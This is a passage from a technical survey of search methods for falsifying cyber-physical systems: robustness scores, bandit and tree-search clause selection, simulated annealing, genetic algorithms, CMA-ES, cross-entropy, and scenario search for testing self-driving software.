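Additive semantics doesn't solve the scale problem either. With margins of 75 for speed and 1780 for the engine, the combined strength is 72.0. Halving the engine margin lowers it only to 69.2, while halving the speed margin lowers it to 36.7. Zhang and colleagues also found that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem, and they doubt that any fixed formula would.

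For requirements with deadlines, Lidén Eddeland mentions a version of STL that averages over the time window. A run that meets its deadline early then scores higher than one that barely meets it, so the search can push the event later until it misses the deadline.

CRLFal, the competition tool that uses reinforcement learning, gives feedback during the run instead of one number at the end. Its agent chooses the input step by step. After each step, a monitor estimates how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation, and the agent receives that estimate as its reward.

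A search can also keep a separate score for each clause. This is easy when "and" joins the clauses, because breaking any one of them breaks the whole requirement. The competition's AT6abc joins AT6a with two similar requirements. If the engine stays below 3000 rpm, one limits the car's speed to 50 for 8 seconds and the other limits it to 65 for 20 seconds. One simulation gives the scores for all three, so the search can track progress on each. ConBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation, builds on this idea.

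### Requirements that hold because nothing triggers them

According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have the form "always, if A then B", where A is a trigger and B is the response that must follow. If A never happens, the requirement is vacuously satisfied, meaning it holds regardless of how the system would have responded to A.

AT6a is easy to satisfy in this way. The hard acceleration in the earlier example, at 4500 rpm, scored +1500, and from there the search can lower the score only by reducing the engine speed. The simplest way to do this is to accelerate gently, but that also keeps the car under 35. The search has to find the narrower set of inputs that gain speed quickly at low revs, and the score at 4500 rpm does not guide the search toward them.

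One repair uses the input and output labels from the request-and-grant example, which let a tool distinguish runs in which the trigger never occurred from runs in which the system responded well. Another repair measures the response only while the trigger is active. The search then gets no credit for runs in which the trigger stays far from active, but it needs other guidance until it first activates the trigger.

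Zhang and colleagues use the second idea in both directions. A failure needs A to be true and B false at the same moment, so the search can start from moments when A is true and try to make B false, or start from moments when B is false and try to make A true.

Suppose that, in a run tested against the rule about 4000 rpm and a speed of 20, the engine passes 4000 rpm only while the car is doing 80. Earlier, while the car was below 20, the engine peaked at 3500 rpm. The search can either slow the car by 60 while the engine is fast or raise the engine speed by 500 while the car is slow. The ordinary score is 60, which reflects only the first option. Measuring the two distances separately gives the search both, and the run is a counterexample if either falls below zero.

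### Bandits that choose a clause

The search still has to decide which clause to try to break. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide coins between machines that have paid well and machines that might turn out to be better. Each clause is a machine, and playing it means using some of the simulations to try to break that clause.

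The reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced the clause's score:

(highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far.

Lowering the speed distance from 60 to 54 gives a reward of 0.1, and lowering the engine distance from 500 to 250 gives 0.5. Switching to revolutions per hour changes the engine distances to 30,000 and 15,000, but the reward is still 0.5. The method compares only the proportional improvement in each clause, so it never compares rpm with road speed.

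They tried two standard rules for choosing the next clause. The first usually takes the clause with the best average reward and occasionally picks one at random. The second, UCB1, adds a bonus to each clause's average:

c · √(2 ln(k − 1) / N),

where k is the number of the current attempt, N is how often the search has tried this clause, and c sets the size of the bonus. A neglected clause has a small N and so a large bonus, which means the search eventually returns to it.

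The tests compared the bandit method with Breach, using CMA-ES in both, and multiplied signals by factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Rescaling had almost no effect on the bandit method, which also did better than Breach on benchmarks that don't suffer much from the scale problem. However, it handles only two clauses joined by "and" or "or" inside an "always". For "if A then B", it also assumes that making A true and making B false are each easy, but hard to do at the same time. Otherwise, there are no suitable moments to measure.

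### ForeSee

ForeSee extends the idea to requirements with many nested parts. It scores one part numerically and treats the rest as true or false, so it never compares numbers from different signals.

To select that part, ForeSee starts with the whole requirement and picks one branch at every "and" or "or" until it reaches a single comparison. The requirement "always (A and B) or C" has three such paths, ending at A, B and C. At each moment, it combines the chosen branch with the others as follows:

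- At an "and", if any other branch is false, the score is minus infinity, because the requirement is already broken there. Otherwise it is the score of the chosen branch.
- At an "or", if any other branch is true, the score is plus infinity, because no failure is possible there. Otherwise it is the score of the chosen branch.

"Always" and "eventually" still take the minimum and maximum over time. ForeSee's developers proved that a positive score always means a pass and a negative one a violation, whichever path the tool uses. The path affects only how well the score guides the search. For example, if a requirement says that the gear must be below 6 and the speed below 130, a car with a four-speed gearbox can never violate the gear condition, so the gear branch is useless to the search. Under ordinary robustness, the gear condition also keeps the score at 2 in fourth gear until the speed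 passes 128. If ForeSee picks the speed branch, the score is the speed margin at every moment.

ForeSee finds a good path with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree's branches are the choices at each "and" and "or". One round works like this:

1. Starting at the top, ForeSee tries each branch once in random order. After that, it picks branches with UCB1.
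2. When it reaches a single comparison, it runs CMA-ES for ten generations on the score for that path. If it has used the path before, it continues from where it stopped.
3. If the score becomes negative, the search ends with a counterexample.
4. Otherwise it calculates a reward from the fraction by which the score has fallen, and updates every branch on the path.

Over many rounds, most simulations go to the paths where the score is falling fastest. There is one path for each comparison in the requirement, so the extra work grows only in proportion to the requirement's length.

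The original evaluation used 30 requirements on three Simulink models: the automatic transmission, a fuel controller and a free-floating robot. ForeSee and Breach each had 30 runs per requirement and 900 seconds per run. Breach used the same CMA-ES optimiser with ordinary robustness as its score, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of changing the score.

ForeSee succeeded more often than Breach on 25 of the 30 requirements, and the developers count 15 of those as large improvements. On four requirements, Breach found a counterexample in at most 2 of 30 runs, while ForeSee found one in at least 29. Among successful runs, neither tool was clearly faster. When the developers rescaled signals in six requirements, Breach's success rate changed sharply, but ForeSee's did not.

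These results are strong evidence that ForeSee deals with the scale problem, but they don't show how well it does on requirements in general, because its developers chose only requirements with at least two signals, where the problem can occur. Breach did better on four requirements, one of them by a wide margin. For that requirement, a failure needed every part to be false at once, and each part was hard to make false. No path was better than the others, so ForeSee wasted time comparing them.

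### What no repair fixes

No score has proved best for every model and requirement. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (Lidén Eddeland and Åkesson, 2020) tested three scores, or objective functions, with four optimisers on a set of benchmark problems. A graded score typically found more failures than a Boolean one, which records only pass or fail, but the best score depended on both the model and the requirement. An engineer with a new system therefore can't tell in advance which score to use and may have to try several.

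The repairs also can't add information that the signals lack. If a failure depends only on the selected gear, every path in ForeSee ends at a gear and gives a flat score. The repairs don't help either if the inputs that lower the score lead the search away from the failure, as gentle acceleration can on AT6a.

A search can avoid both problems by not using the score for guidance. Ernst and Fejlek propose output space exploration, which tries to produce as many kinds of behaviour as possible. It picks a random target, such as a speed of 90 at second 12, finds the earlier run that came closest, and makes a random change to that run's input. Some targets combine two or three points in time. Since the method never uses the requirement to choose inputs, one set of simulations can test many requirements.

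On 40 requirements for the automatic transmission, with ten runs each, exploration found a counterexample in 385 of 400 cases, the hill climber guided by robustness in 382, and CMA-ES in 367. On 18 requirements for the five-car chain, exploration succeeded in 175 of 180 cases, the hill climber in 129, and CMA-ES in 98. However, exploration had 10,000 simulations to share among all the requirements of a model, while the optimisers had 2,500 for each requirement. Exploration therefore uses fewer simulations in total when an engineer has dozens of requirements to test, but for any single requirement it had four times as many as the optimisers.

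The score still helped on some requirements. One requirement prohibits the engine from exceeding 4770 rpm and then dropping to 1000 rpm within a second. The hill climber found a counterexample to it in eight of ten runs, while exploration found one in six runs, even with its larger budget.

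## Simulated annealing: a random walk that sometimes accepts a worse input

A hill climber gets stuck at a local minimum, an input whose score would rise with any small change, even if the system still passes on that input. To escape, simulated annealing sometimes moves to a worse input, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. The score-guided random walk of Nghiem and colleagues and the original search in S-TaLiRo both work this way.

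The name comes from an analogy with a hot solid that settles into a low-energy state as it cools. Romeijn and Smith (1994), in *Simulated Annealing for Constrained Global Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1953 physics paper. In falsification, the "energy" is the robustness score.

### The algorithm

1. Draw a starting input at random, simulate it and compute its score.
2. Propose a new input based on the current one.
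3. Simulate the proposal and compute its score. If the score is negative, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If the proposal scores no higher than the current input, move to it.
5. If it scores higher, move to it with probability exp(−β × increase), and otherwise stay put.
6. Raise β a little and return to step 2, until the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the current input on AT1 gives a peak speed of 115, for a score of 5, and the proposal peaks at 113, for a score of 7. At β = 0.5, the search accepts this increase of 2 with probability exp(−1), or 37%. At β = 2, the probability is exp(−4), about 2%. Even at β = 0.5, the search accepts an increase of 10 less than 1% of the time. The search therefore explores widely at first and later behaves much like a hill climber.

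Many texts write the probability as exp(−increase/T), where the temperature T is 1/β, so cooling means raising β. Abbas and colleagues call β itself a "temperature" parameter, although a larger β makes the search colder.

A good value of β depends on the units of the score. A loss of 2 matters when the score is a margin in road speed but is trivial when the score is in engine revolutions per minute. Abbas and colleagues therefore adjust β during the search so that the walk accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. They raise β when the walk accepts most proposals and lower it when the walk rejects most. A walk in a local minimum rejects nearly every proposal, so β falls and the walk becomes more likely to climb out.

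### Hit-and-run: proposing an input that stays within the limits

Step 2 leaves open how to choose the proposal. Drawing it uniformly from all inputs would give little advantage over random search. Drawing it from a bell curve around the current input keeps it close, but many proposals would break the limits on the input. Abbas and colleagues use a method called hit-and-run, which always gives a legal proposal:

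1. Draw a random direction in the space of inputs.
2. Work out how far the current input can move along that line, forwards and backwards, before it leaves the allowed set.
3. Draw a step length between those two limits, from a distribution centred near zero, and take the step.

When each number has its own range, the second step is simple arithmetic. For other convex sets, a program can find the limits by bisection, trying a distance and halving the interval each time. Short steps change the score little, so the walk accepts more of them. Abbas and colleagues therefore tune the spread of the step lengths along with β to control the acceptance rate.

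Hit-and-run works badly if the allowed set is very thin in some direction, for example when a rule forces two pedal values to be almost equal. Moving in nearly any random direction then leaves the set almost immediately. Choosing directions that fit the set's shape, or rescaling the inputs first, addresses this.

### Annealing against random search

In the steam boiler study by Abdellatif-Kaddour and colleagues, plain annealing performed worse than random sampling. Each proposal added one fault to the test case, removed one, or moved one to another cycle of the control program. The temperature started at 100 and fell by 5% after every simulation.

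In the first experiment, the search could stop at an explosion or at a "dangerous situation", in which the control program's estimate of the boiler's state differed from the true state. The researchers ran each method from 35 random seeds. For test cases with faults in the first five cycles, random sampling needed an average of 3.8 simulations and annealing needed 12.7. Results were similar for the other classes of test cases.

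That target was easy, which favours random sampling. In the harder second experiment, the steam sensor had already failed in cycle 3 without the control program detecting it, and the search had to find further faults that would lead to an explosion. One solution was a pump fault in cycle 4 and a water-level sensor fault in cycle 8. Without the steam sensor fault, the boiler shuts down safely after those two faults. With up to 100 simulations per run, plain annealing found an explosion from 6 of the 35 seeds, and random sampling found one from 17.

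A revised version, which dropped the temperature, succeeded from 20. When a proposed input was worse, it moved there with 30% probability, stayed put with 30%, and restarted from a new random input with 40%. The difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the benefit over random sampling questionable.

They blame plain annealing's results on its dependence on the starting point, since a walk that changes one fault at a time needs many simulations to get far from where it began. Their hand-made score probably contributed. It was the smallest of four costs, one of which stayed at 25 until the boiler exploded, so no run could score above 25. With the constants they chose, the two costs based on the number of faults drop below 25 only if a test injects no faults or all ten. Much of the search space may therefore have been a plateau, where annealing accepts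 every step and becomes a random search that moves in small steps.

Abbas and colleagues compared simulated annealing, using scores computed from temporal-logic formulas, with uniform random search in 100 runs per requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The first of the two systems was the automatic transmission, with no braking and seven control points for the throttle. The second was a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit used to convert analogue signals to digital ones, whose three internal states must stay between −1 and 1. That requirement is harder to break when the input range is narrower.

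| Requirement | Runs with a counterexample: annealing | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: car always below 120, or engine always below 4500 rpm | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission: never 120 and then 125 within ten seconds | 51 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

Random search did slightly better where failures were common, and annealing did much better where they were rare. Neither method found an input that violated either of two other transmission requirements in any run. Abbas and colleagues think annealing missed the easy failures because some walks stayed in local minima, and they did not use restarts in this comparison. They advise using random search early in a design, when errors are common, and switching to annealing as the design matures.

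They also state that when both methods fail, annealing still ends with lower scores. Their transmission results support this. On the requirement about 120 and 125, failed annealing runs ended at 0.42 on average and failed random runs at 0.96. But the modulator results contradict the claim. With inputs within ±0.40, the averages were 0.06 for annealing and 0.03 for random search, as one would expect if the failed walks had been stuck.

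A second set of experiments dealt with requirements on discrete modes, such as whether the gearbox is shifting up. A plain score is often flat for such requirements, so Abbas and colleagues scored each system run with two numbers, the number of mode changes separating it from a violation and a distance in the continuous signals. The walk compares the mode counts first and the distances only if the counts are equal, with a separate β for each. On one transmission requirement, annealing succeeded in 94 search runs and random search in 55. On the hardest requirement of another benchmark, the better of two annealing versions succeeded in 47 and random search in 5. Counting mode changes requires a list of the modes and which can follow which, so this method is not fully closed-box.

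### When one input limits all the others

Hit-and-run draws a single step length for the whole list of numbers, so whichever number would reach its limit first restricts the step for all of them. Suppose two throttle values, each allowed between 0 and 100, are at 95 and 50, and the random direction raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 per unit of length. The first value reaches 100 after 8.3 units, so the step can be no longer than that. The second value would not reach 100 until 62.5 units, but in this step it can rise by less than 7.

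This gets worse as the list grows. A uniformly random number has a 10% chance of lying in the outermost 5% at either end of its range. The chance that at least one number does is 65% for a list of ten and almost 100% for a list of two hundred. The problem is also severe near inputs such as full throttle with no braking, where every number is at an end of its range. The counterexamples to AT1 lie near such inputs.

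Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, noticed the effect while testing a soccer wheelchair. They fix it by drawing a separate direction and step length for each input signal. A brake signal near its limit then no longer limits the throttle's step, although the control points within one signal still share a step.

To measure the benefit, they gave the automatic transmission a second, unconnected input with 210 control points. Annealing with a single step length then broke the requirement about 120 and 125 in 1 of 100 runs, compared with the 51 that Abbas and colleagues found with the throttle alone. Separate step lengths raised this to 54. The dummy input is artificial, but separate step lengths helped as much on the modulator, whose input is only 13 numbers. The number of successful runs rose from 11 to 100 with inputs within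 ±0.35, and from 2 to 86 within ±0.30.

Aerts and colleagues also searched over the number of control points. An outer annealing loop proposes a number, and an inner one searches for the worst signal with that many points. The lowest score the inner search finds becomes the score for that number. For comparison, they ran the same inner search with randomly chosen numbers of points.

On the requirement about 120 and 125, the outer loop raised the number of successful runs from 7 to all 25. Searching for the right control-point numbers helped there because only a small range of them could produce a counterexample. On the modulator, where many different numbers worked, the gain was smaller, from 14 to 20 of 25 runs at ±0.30. With both fixes, every run found a counterexample even at ±0.15. However, each of these runs could use up to 40,000 simulations, about 27 times the competition's limit.

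### What the convergence proofs promise

Robini (2012) attributes annealing's popularity to its ease of implementation and its global convergence, meaning that under certain conditions it approaches the lowest score in the search space. Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) shows how slowly the temperature must fall when the set of inputs is finite. If the temperature after t steps is c/ln(1 + t), the walk converges to the lowest-scoring inputs if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. A local minimum's depth is how far the score must rise along the easiest route from it to a global minimum, as the National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains.

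This schedule cools extremely slowly. If the depth is 5, the temperature after 1,500 simulations is still 0.68, and the walk still accepts an increase of 1 about 23% of the time. Cooling to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10²¹ simulations. A closed-box search also provides no way to determine the depth.

Abbas and colleagues report that, for a fixed β and a finite set of inputs, the walk in the long run visits each input with a frequency proportional to exp(−β × score). At β = 0.5, it would visit an input that scores 1 about 20 times as often as one that scores 7. But the time needed to reach these frequencies grows with the number of possible inputs, and ten pedal values with 100 levels each already give 10²⁰ possible inputs.

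For continuous inputs, Romeijn and Smith describe a result that annealing with hit-and-run steps converges no matter how fast it cools, because a single step can land anywhere in the allowed set. Random search can also land anywhere, and it gets arbitrarily close to the lowest score if it runs forever. The result therefore gives no reason to expect annealing to be faster than random search.

It also requires a continuous score, but gear shifts can make the score jump. *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2012) derives conditions under which annealing still converges to a global minimum when the score is discontinuous, or when it is a vector, such as the pair of mode count and distance. If the lowest score is negative, a search that meets these conditions will eventually find a counterexample.

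A guarantee that simulated annealing will eventually find the minimum does not limit the number of simulations it may need. *Simulated Annealing* (2007) develops guarantees for a finite number of steps and reports that none existed before for continuous inputs. The inputs that give the exact minimum usually form a set of zero volume, so the probability of hitting one in finitely many steps is zero. Falsification is easier in this respect, because any negative score is enough. Even so, the chance of success within 1,500 simulations depends on how large the failing region is and how high the score rises around it, and the tester knows neither.

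### Limits of a single walk

Even after a thousand simulations, annealing bases its next proposal only on the current input. A tool can store the lowest-scoring run for its final report, but the walk doesn't use it. If the walk leaves a promising region, nothing guides it back, and it may simulate inputs almost identical to earlier ones. Ignoring earlier results is a bigger drawback when each simulation takes an hour.

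The cooling schedule also has to suit the simulation budget. In the boiler study, a 5% drop per simulation took the temperature from 100 to 0.6 over 100 simulations. With a budget of 1,500, the same rule would bring it below 0.01 after 180 simulations, and the remaining 1,320 would be almost pure hill climbing. Spreading the same cooling over the whole budget would require a drop of about 0.34% per simulation. Abdellatif-Kaddour and colleagues needed many trials to choose their parameters, and the simulation counts they report for each method don't include those trials.

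Annealing is still used, for example in ATheNA, but S-TaLiRo's developers mostly chose a different optimiser for the 2020 competition. Ernst (2020) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2020* that the tool used a method with adaptive restarts on everything except one version of a steam condenser benchmark, where it combined annealing with a local search.

Annealing is also hard to speed up with more computers, because each proposal depends on whether the walk accepted the previous one. A common workaround is to run several walks at once. *Hybrid optimization and Bayesian inference techniques for a non-smooth radiation detection problem* (2016) does this, comparing the walks periodically and stopping all of them when one meets a stopping criterion. If each simulation takes an hour, ten parallel walks would finish 1,500 simulations in about six days instead of two months. But each walk would have only 150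 steps to cool, while random search can divide its simulations among ten computers without any such drawback.

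## Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies: searching with a population

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of inputs, whereas annealing keeps only one. In each round, called a generation, the genetic algorithm discards inputs with poor scores and builds new ones from the rest. Corso and colleagues note that such methods have no convergence guarantees and rely largely on heuristics, but can work well when the space of inputs is very large. One of their examples is a search for failures in systems that keep several aircraft from colliding.

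### One generation, step by step

1. Draw a starting population at random, say 50 inputs, then simulate each one and compute its score.
2. Select pairs of parents, favouring low scores.
3. Cross each pair by combining parts of the two lists of numbers into new lists, the children.
4. Mutate the children by changing a few of their numbers at random.
5. Simulate the children, let them replace some or all of the old population, and return to step 2.

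The search stops when an input scores below zero. Many versions copy the best input unchanged into the next generation, so the lowest score in the population never rises.

A common way to select a parent is a tournament, which draws two inputs at random and keeps the one with the lower score. In a population of 50, the best input wins about 4% of tournaments and the worst wins 0.04%. A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so their units don't matter and there is no parameter like annealing's β to adjust. Roulette-wheel selection instead gives each input a chance of being selected that depends on the size of its score, so the units do matter.

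Mutation supplies values that the population lacks. Crossover that only swaps numbers can't produce a throttle value of 100 if no parent contains it, and selection may already have removed the last input that did.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) used a genetic algorithm on the automatic transmission as part of a larger method. The population had 150 inputs, with a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.01. Each input was a sequence of 30 steps, and at each step each of the two pedals was either fully pressed or released. Even this coarse format allows 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, inputs.

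### When crossover helps and when it does harm

The simplest crossover cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the parts after the cut. The example below does this on AT1, cutting after the third throttle point. The first parent is the input that narrowly passed earlier, and the second is invented for illustration. None of the four runs uses the brake.

| Input | Throttle at the seven control points | Score on AT1 |
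|---|---|---|
| First parent | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.42 |
| Second parent | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | well above zero |
| First child | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | −0.21 |
| Second child | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | well above zero |

Neither parent violates the requirement, but the first child does. The example overstates the benefit of crossover a little. The second parent accelerates mostly after the 20-second window has closed, so its score is poor, and selection would probably have removed it from a population that had already improved. Mutation could also have found this failure by raising the first parent's fourth throttle value to 100, since the later values then make no difference in the first 20 seconds.

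Crossover with a single cut works best when numbers whose effects depend on each other sit close together in the list. In the ten-number format, the cut can fall in nine places. It separates two neighbouring throttle points with probability 1/9, but the first throttle point and the first brake point, which are first and eighth in the list, with probability 7/9. Ordering the list by time instead of by pedal would put these two next to each other. Uniform crossover, which Waga used, picks each number from either parent at random, so it separates any two numbers half the time.

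Crossover can also break up combinations that selection has preserved. Suppose a counterexample must hold the car's speed between 50 and 60. One parent comes close with light throttle and no brake, and another with heavy throttle and some brake. If they swap brake values, one child slows the car down and the other speeds it up, so both children are worse than their parents.

Another kind of crossover averages the parents, which pulls the population away from extremes such as full throttle, where AT1 fails. Simulated binary crossover avoids this by placing two children symmetrically about the parents' midpoint, sometimes slightly outside the parents' range. For example, parents with throttle values of 40 and 60 might have children with 39 and 61. The children land closer to their parents as the parents become more alike.

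### CMA-ES: learning which way to search

CMA-ES does without pairs of parents. It draws each generation from a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over inputs, and then changes the distribution to fit the best results. The distribution has a mean m, an overall step size σ, and a covariance matrix C that describes which numbers should vary together. A generation works like this:

1. Draw λ inputs and simulate them. For n numbers, a common default is λ = 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, which gives 10 for AT1.
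2. Rank the inputs by score and keep the best half.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the inputs kept, with more weight on lower scores.
4. Reshape C so that the next sample spreads further in the directions that led from the old mean to good inputs.
5. Increase σ if the mean has been moving steadily in one direction, and reduce it if recent moves have cancelled out.

Leaving out an extra term for the mean's recent path, step 4 is

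C ← (1 − c)·C + c · Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ, with yᵢ = (xᵢ − old mean)/σ,

where the xᵢ are the inputs kept, the wᵢ are their weights, and c is a small learning rate.

Reshaping the covariance matrix C helps when input values have to change together. To hold a steady speed, a driver who presses the throttle harder must also brake harder, so the good inputs lie along a narrow diagonal valley. Changing one pedal at a time leaves this valley, but CMA-ES can learn to increase both together. Learning C takes longer when the input has more values, because C has 55 separate entries for ten values and 820 for forty.

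Falsification tools often use CMA-ES because it has few settings to tune and uses only the order of the scores. It also adapts to inputs with different ranges, such as throttle and brake. It did well in an early comparison, *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), which tested three of Breach's optimisers and random search. Each method had ten runs per requirement and up to 900 seconds per run. Nelder–Mead, the second optimiser in the table, moves a small cluster of points downhill.

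| Requirement | CMA-ES | Nelder–Mead | Annealing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 30 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car: speed at least 20 in third gear | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Car: speed does not stay within 53–57 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Car: speed stays below 100 until second 29, or above 65 in the last second | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car: no sudden drop from 4770 to 600 rpm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
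| Fuel controller: mixture within 5% of target | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fuel controller: no four-second error above 1% | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Robot: does not reach and slow down at its target | 10 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total out of 80 | 56 | 30 | 25 | 41 |

CMA-ES was clearly the best overall, but random search beat it on two requirements and did better in total than the other two optimisers, simulated annealing and Nelder–Mead. One of these requirements concerns third gear, where the score gives no guidance until the car is in that gear. According to the paper, CMA-ES did well because it explores before it settles on a region, while annealing did worse because it keeps only one good run, and Nelder–Mead because it gets trapped in local minima.

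CMA-ES can get trapped too, since it eventually concentrates its samples in one region. A tool can restart it elsewhere, often with a larger population. CMA-ES can also draw samples outside the input limits. If the mean reaches a corner of the allowed box and the ten numbers vary independently, only about one sample in a thousand falls inside. The tool has to move illegal samples back to the boundary, penalise them or draw again.

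### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also samples from a distribution and refits it to the best results. Its original purpose was to estimate the probability of rare events by learning a distribution that makes them common. For falsification, a simpler version is enough:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the lowest-scoring fraction, often between 1% and 20%.
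3. Choose the distribution that makes the kept inputs most probable, and repeat.

The distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. Suppose a search divides the throttle range into ten cells and starts with a probability of 0.1 for each. If six of the ten best inputs have their fourth throttle value between 90 and 100, that cell's probability becomes 0.6. A cell with none of the ten would drop to zero, and the search could never return to it. To prevent this, the search can mix the new distribution with the old one. With 70% new and 30% old, the two probabilities become 0.45 and 0.03.

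If each of the ten numbers is divided into ten cells, a joint distribution needs 10¹⁰ probabilities. Treating the numbers as independent needs only 100, but loses combinations such as "more throttle with more brake". *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) explored this range of choices, including graphical models, which record only some of the dependencies. For example, if each number depends only on the one before it, about 900 probabilities are enough.

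With a Gaussian, the cross-entropy method is much like CMA-ES but measures the spread differently. If the old mean of a throttle value is 50 and the three best inputs have 70, 80 and 90, both methods move the mean to 80, assuming equal weights. The cross-entropy method measures the spread around the new mean of 80, which gives a standard deviation of about 8. CMA-ES measures it around the old mean of 50, which gives about 31, and then blends this with the earlier spread. CMA-ES therefore keeps searching widely in the direction of improvement, while the cross-entropy method can narrow too early.

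Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos compared the cross-entropy method with other optimisers in S-TaLiRo and found that it discovered violations faster and more consistently. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as beating "Monte-Carlo Sampling" on five benchmarks in that study. "Monte-Carlo Sampling" probably means the annealing-style walk, since Nghiem and colleagues called that walk "Monte-Carlo techniques". The result makes the cross-entropy method a plausible replacement for annealing, but doesn't show how the method compares with CMA-ES.

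### Several scores at once

A tester may want to search for a near collision and a lane departure at the same time. To add the two scores, the tester would have to decide how to weigh closeness to a collision against closeness to leaving the lane. Multi-objective search keeps the scores separate. One input dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The inputs that no other input dominates form the Pareto front.

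These four invented inputs have two scores, both of which the search tries to lower:

| Input | Smallest gap to the car ahead | Smallest distance to the lane line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 60 cm |
| B | 5 m | 20 cm |
| C | 6 m | 25 cm |
| D | 15 m | 3 cm |

B dominates C, and the front consists of A, B and D. Checking dominance never involves comparing a value in metres with one in centimetres, so it avoids the scale problem that can hide one signal behind another.

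NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm, pools parents and children and selects the next generation from them. It takes the Pareto front of the pool first, then the Pareto front of what remains, and continues until the next generation is full. If only part of a front fits, it prefers inputs whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores. This rewards variety only in the scores, so two quite different crashes with the same scores are treated as duplicates.

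Sorting into fronts stops helping when there are many scores. If two inputs have ten independent random scores each, the chance that either dominates the other is only about 0.2%, so almost every input is on the first front. NSGA-III addresses this by spreading the population along a set of reference directions. Other many-objective algorithms keep the input closest to violating each requirement and stop searching on a requirement once they have a counterexample. These algorithms suit testing better, since a tester usually wants to violate each requirement and has little use for an input that nearly violates all ten.

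Testers also want to find different ways of breaking the same requirement. An engineer may learn little more from a hundred crashes with the same cause than from the first. Selection tends to reduce variety because the descendants of one successful input can quickly fill the population. A tool can remove near-duplicates, reward inputs that differ from earlier ones, or restart from new random inputs when the population becomes too uniform.

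### Conflicts before collisions

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more variety by changing what the search looks for first. They tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's self-driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The search set each surrounding vehicle's speed and manoeuvre (straight on, left lane change or right lane change) for every second.

An earlier tool, AV-Fuzzer, used a genetic algorithm to reduce the distance between vehicles, and mostly found the same type of collision again and again. Chen and colleagues started instead with conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. The search has two stages:

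1. A genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. Crossover swaps whole vehicles between scenarios, which keeps each vehicle's speeds and manoeuvres together. If two vehicles use the same place too far apart in time, a mutation speeds up or slows down the one that the search controls.
2. After five rounds, the search takes the scenario with the most conflicts and spends five more rounds trying to turn them into collisions. Its mutations change speeds around the time of a conflict, for example by making the vehicle ahead brake.

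The search also keeps AV-Fuzzer's restarts, which create new random scenarios when the existing ones become too similar. Chen and colleagues compared the search with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, a multi-objective genetic algorithm that also uses mutations built from several driving actions. They ran each method three times on a straight road, with 1,600 search steps per run.

| Average per run | Two-stage search | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
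|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the tested car | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Steps until the last new type | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The two-stage search found more than twice as many types of collision as AV-Fuzzer from about the same number of collisions. Its lead over MOSAT was small, and is less convincing because there were only three runs and the researchers sorted the collisions into types by hand. The two-stage search also wasn't faster at finding a first failure, so it mainly helps testers who plan to keep searching after finding one.

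The search found 7 types without the conflict stage, and 4 when random mutations also replaced the targeted ones. Both parts therefore seem to contribute to the variety, and the targeted mutations depend on knowledge of traffic that a general-purpose genetic algorithm doesn't have.

### Dynasto: a learned adversary and a genetic search

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) starts its genetic algorithm from failures that another method has already found. The tests ran in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator, with one tested car and one adversary on a two-lane highway. They covered two neural-network controllers for the tested car, which received positions and speeds rather than camera images.

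First, reinforcement learning trains the adversary to cause collisions. The adversary could do this just by swerving into the other car, so the reward favours only collisions that pass a set of STL rules. For example, a collision doesn't count if the adversary cut in without leaving a safe distance. Dynasto records the adversary's actions in each valid failure.

The genetic algorithm then replays those actions from new starting conditions, and the tested car responds to the new situation. Each input has eleven numbers: the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of both cars, plus the index of the recording to replay. Dynasto removes inputs that are nearly identical to existing ones. It uses simulated binary crossover, which is poorly suited to the index because consecutively numbered recordings may have nothing in common.

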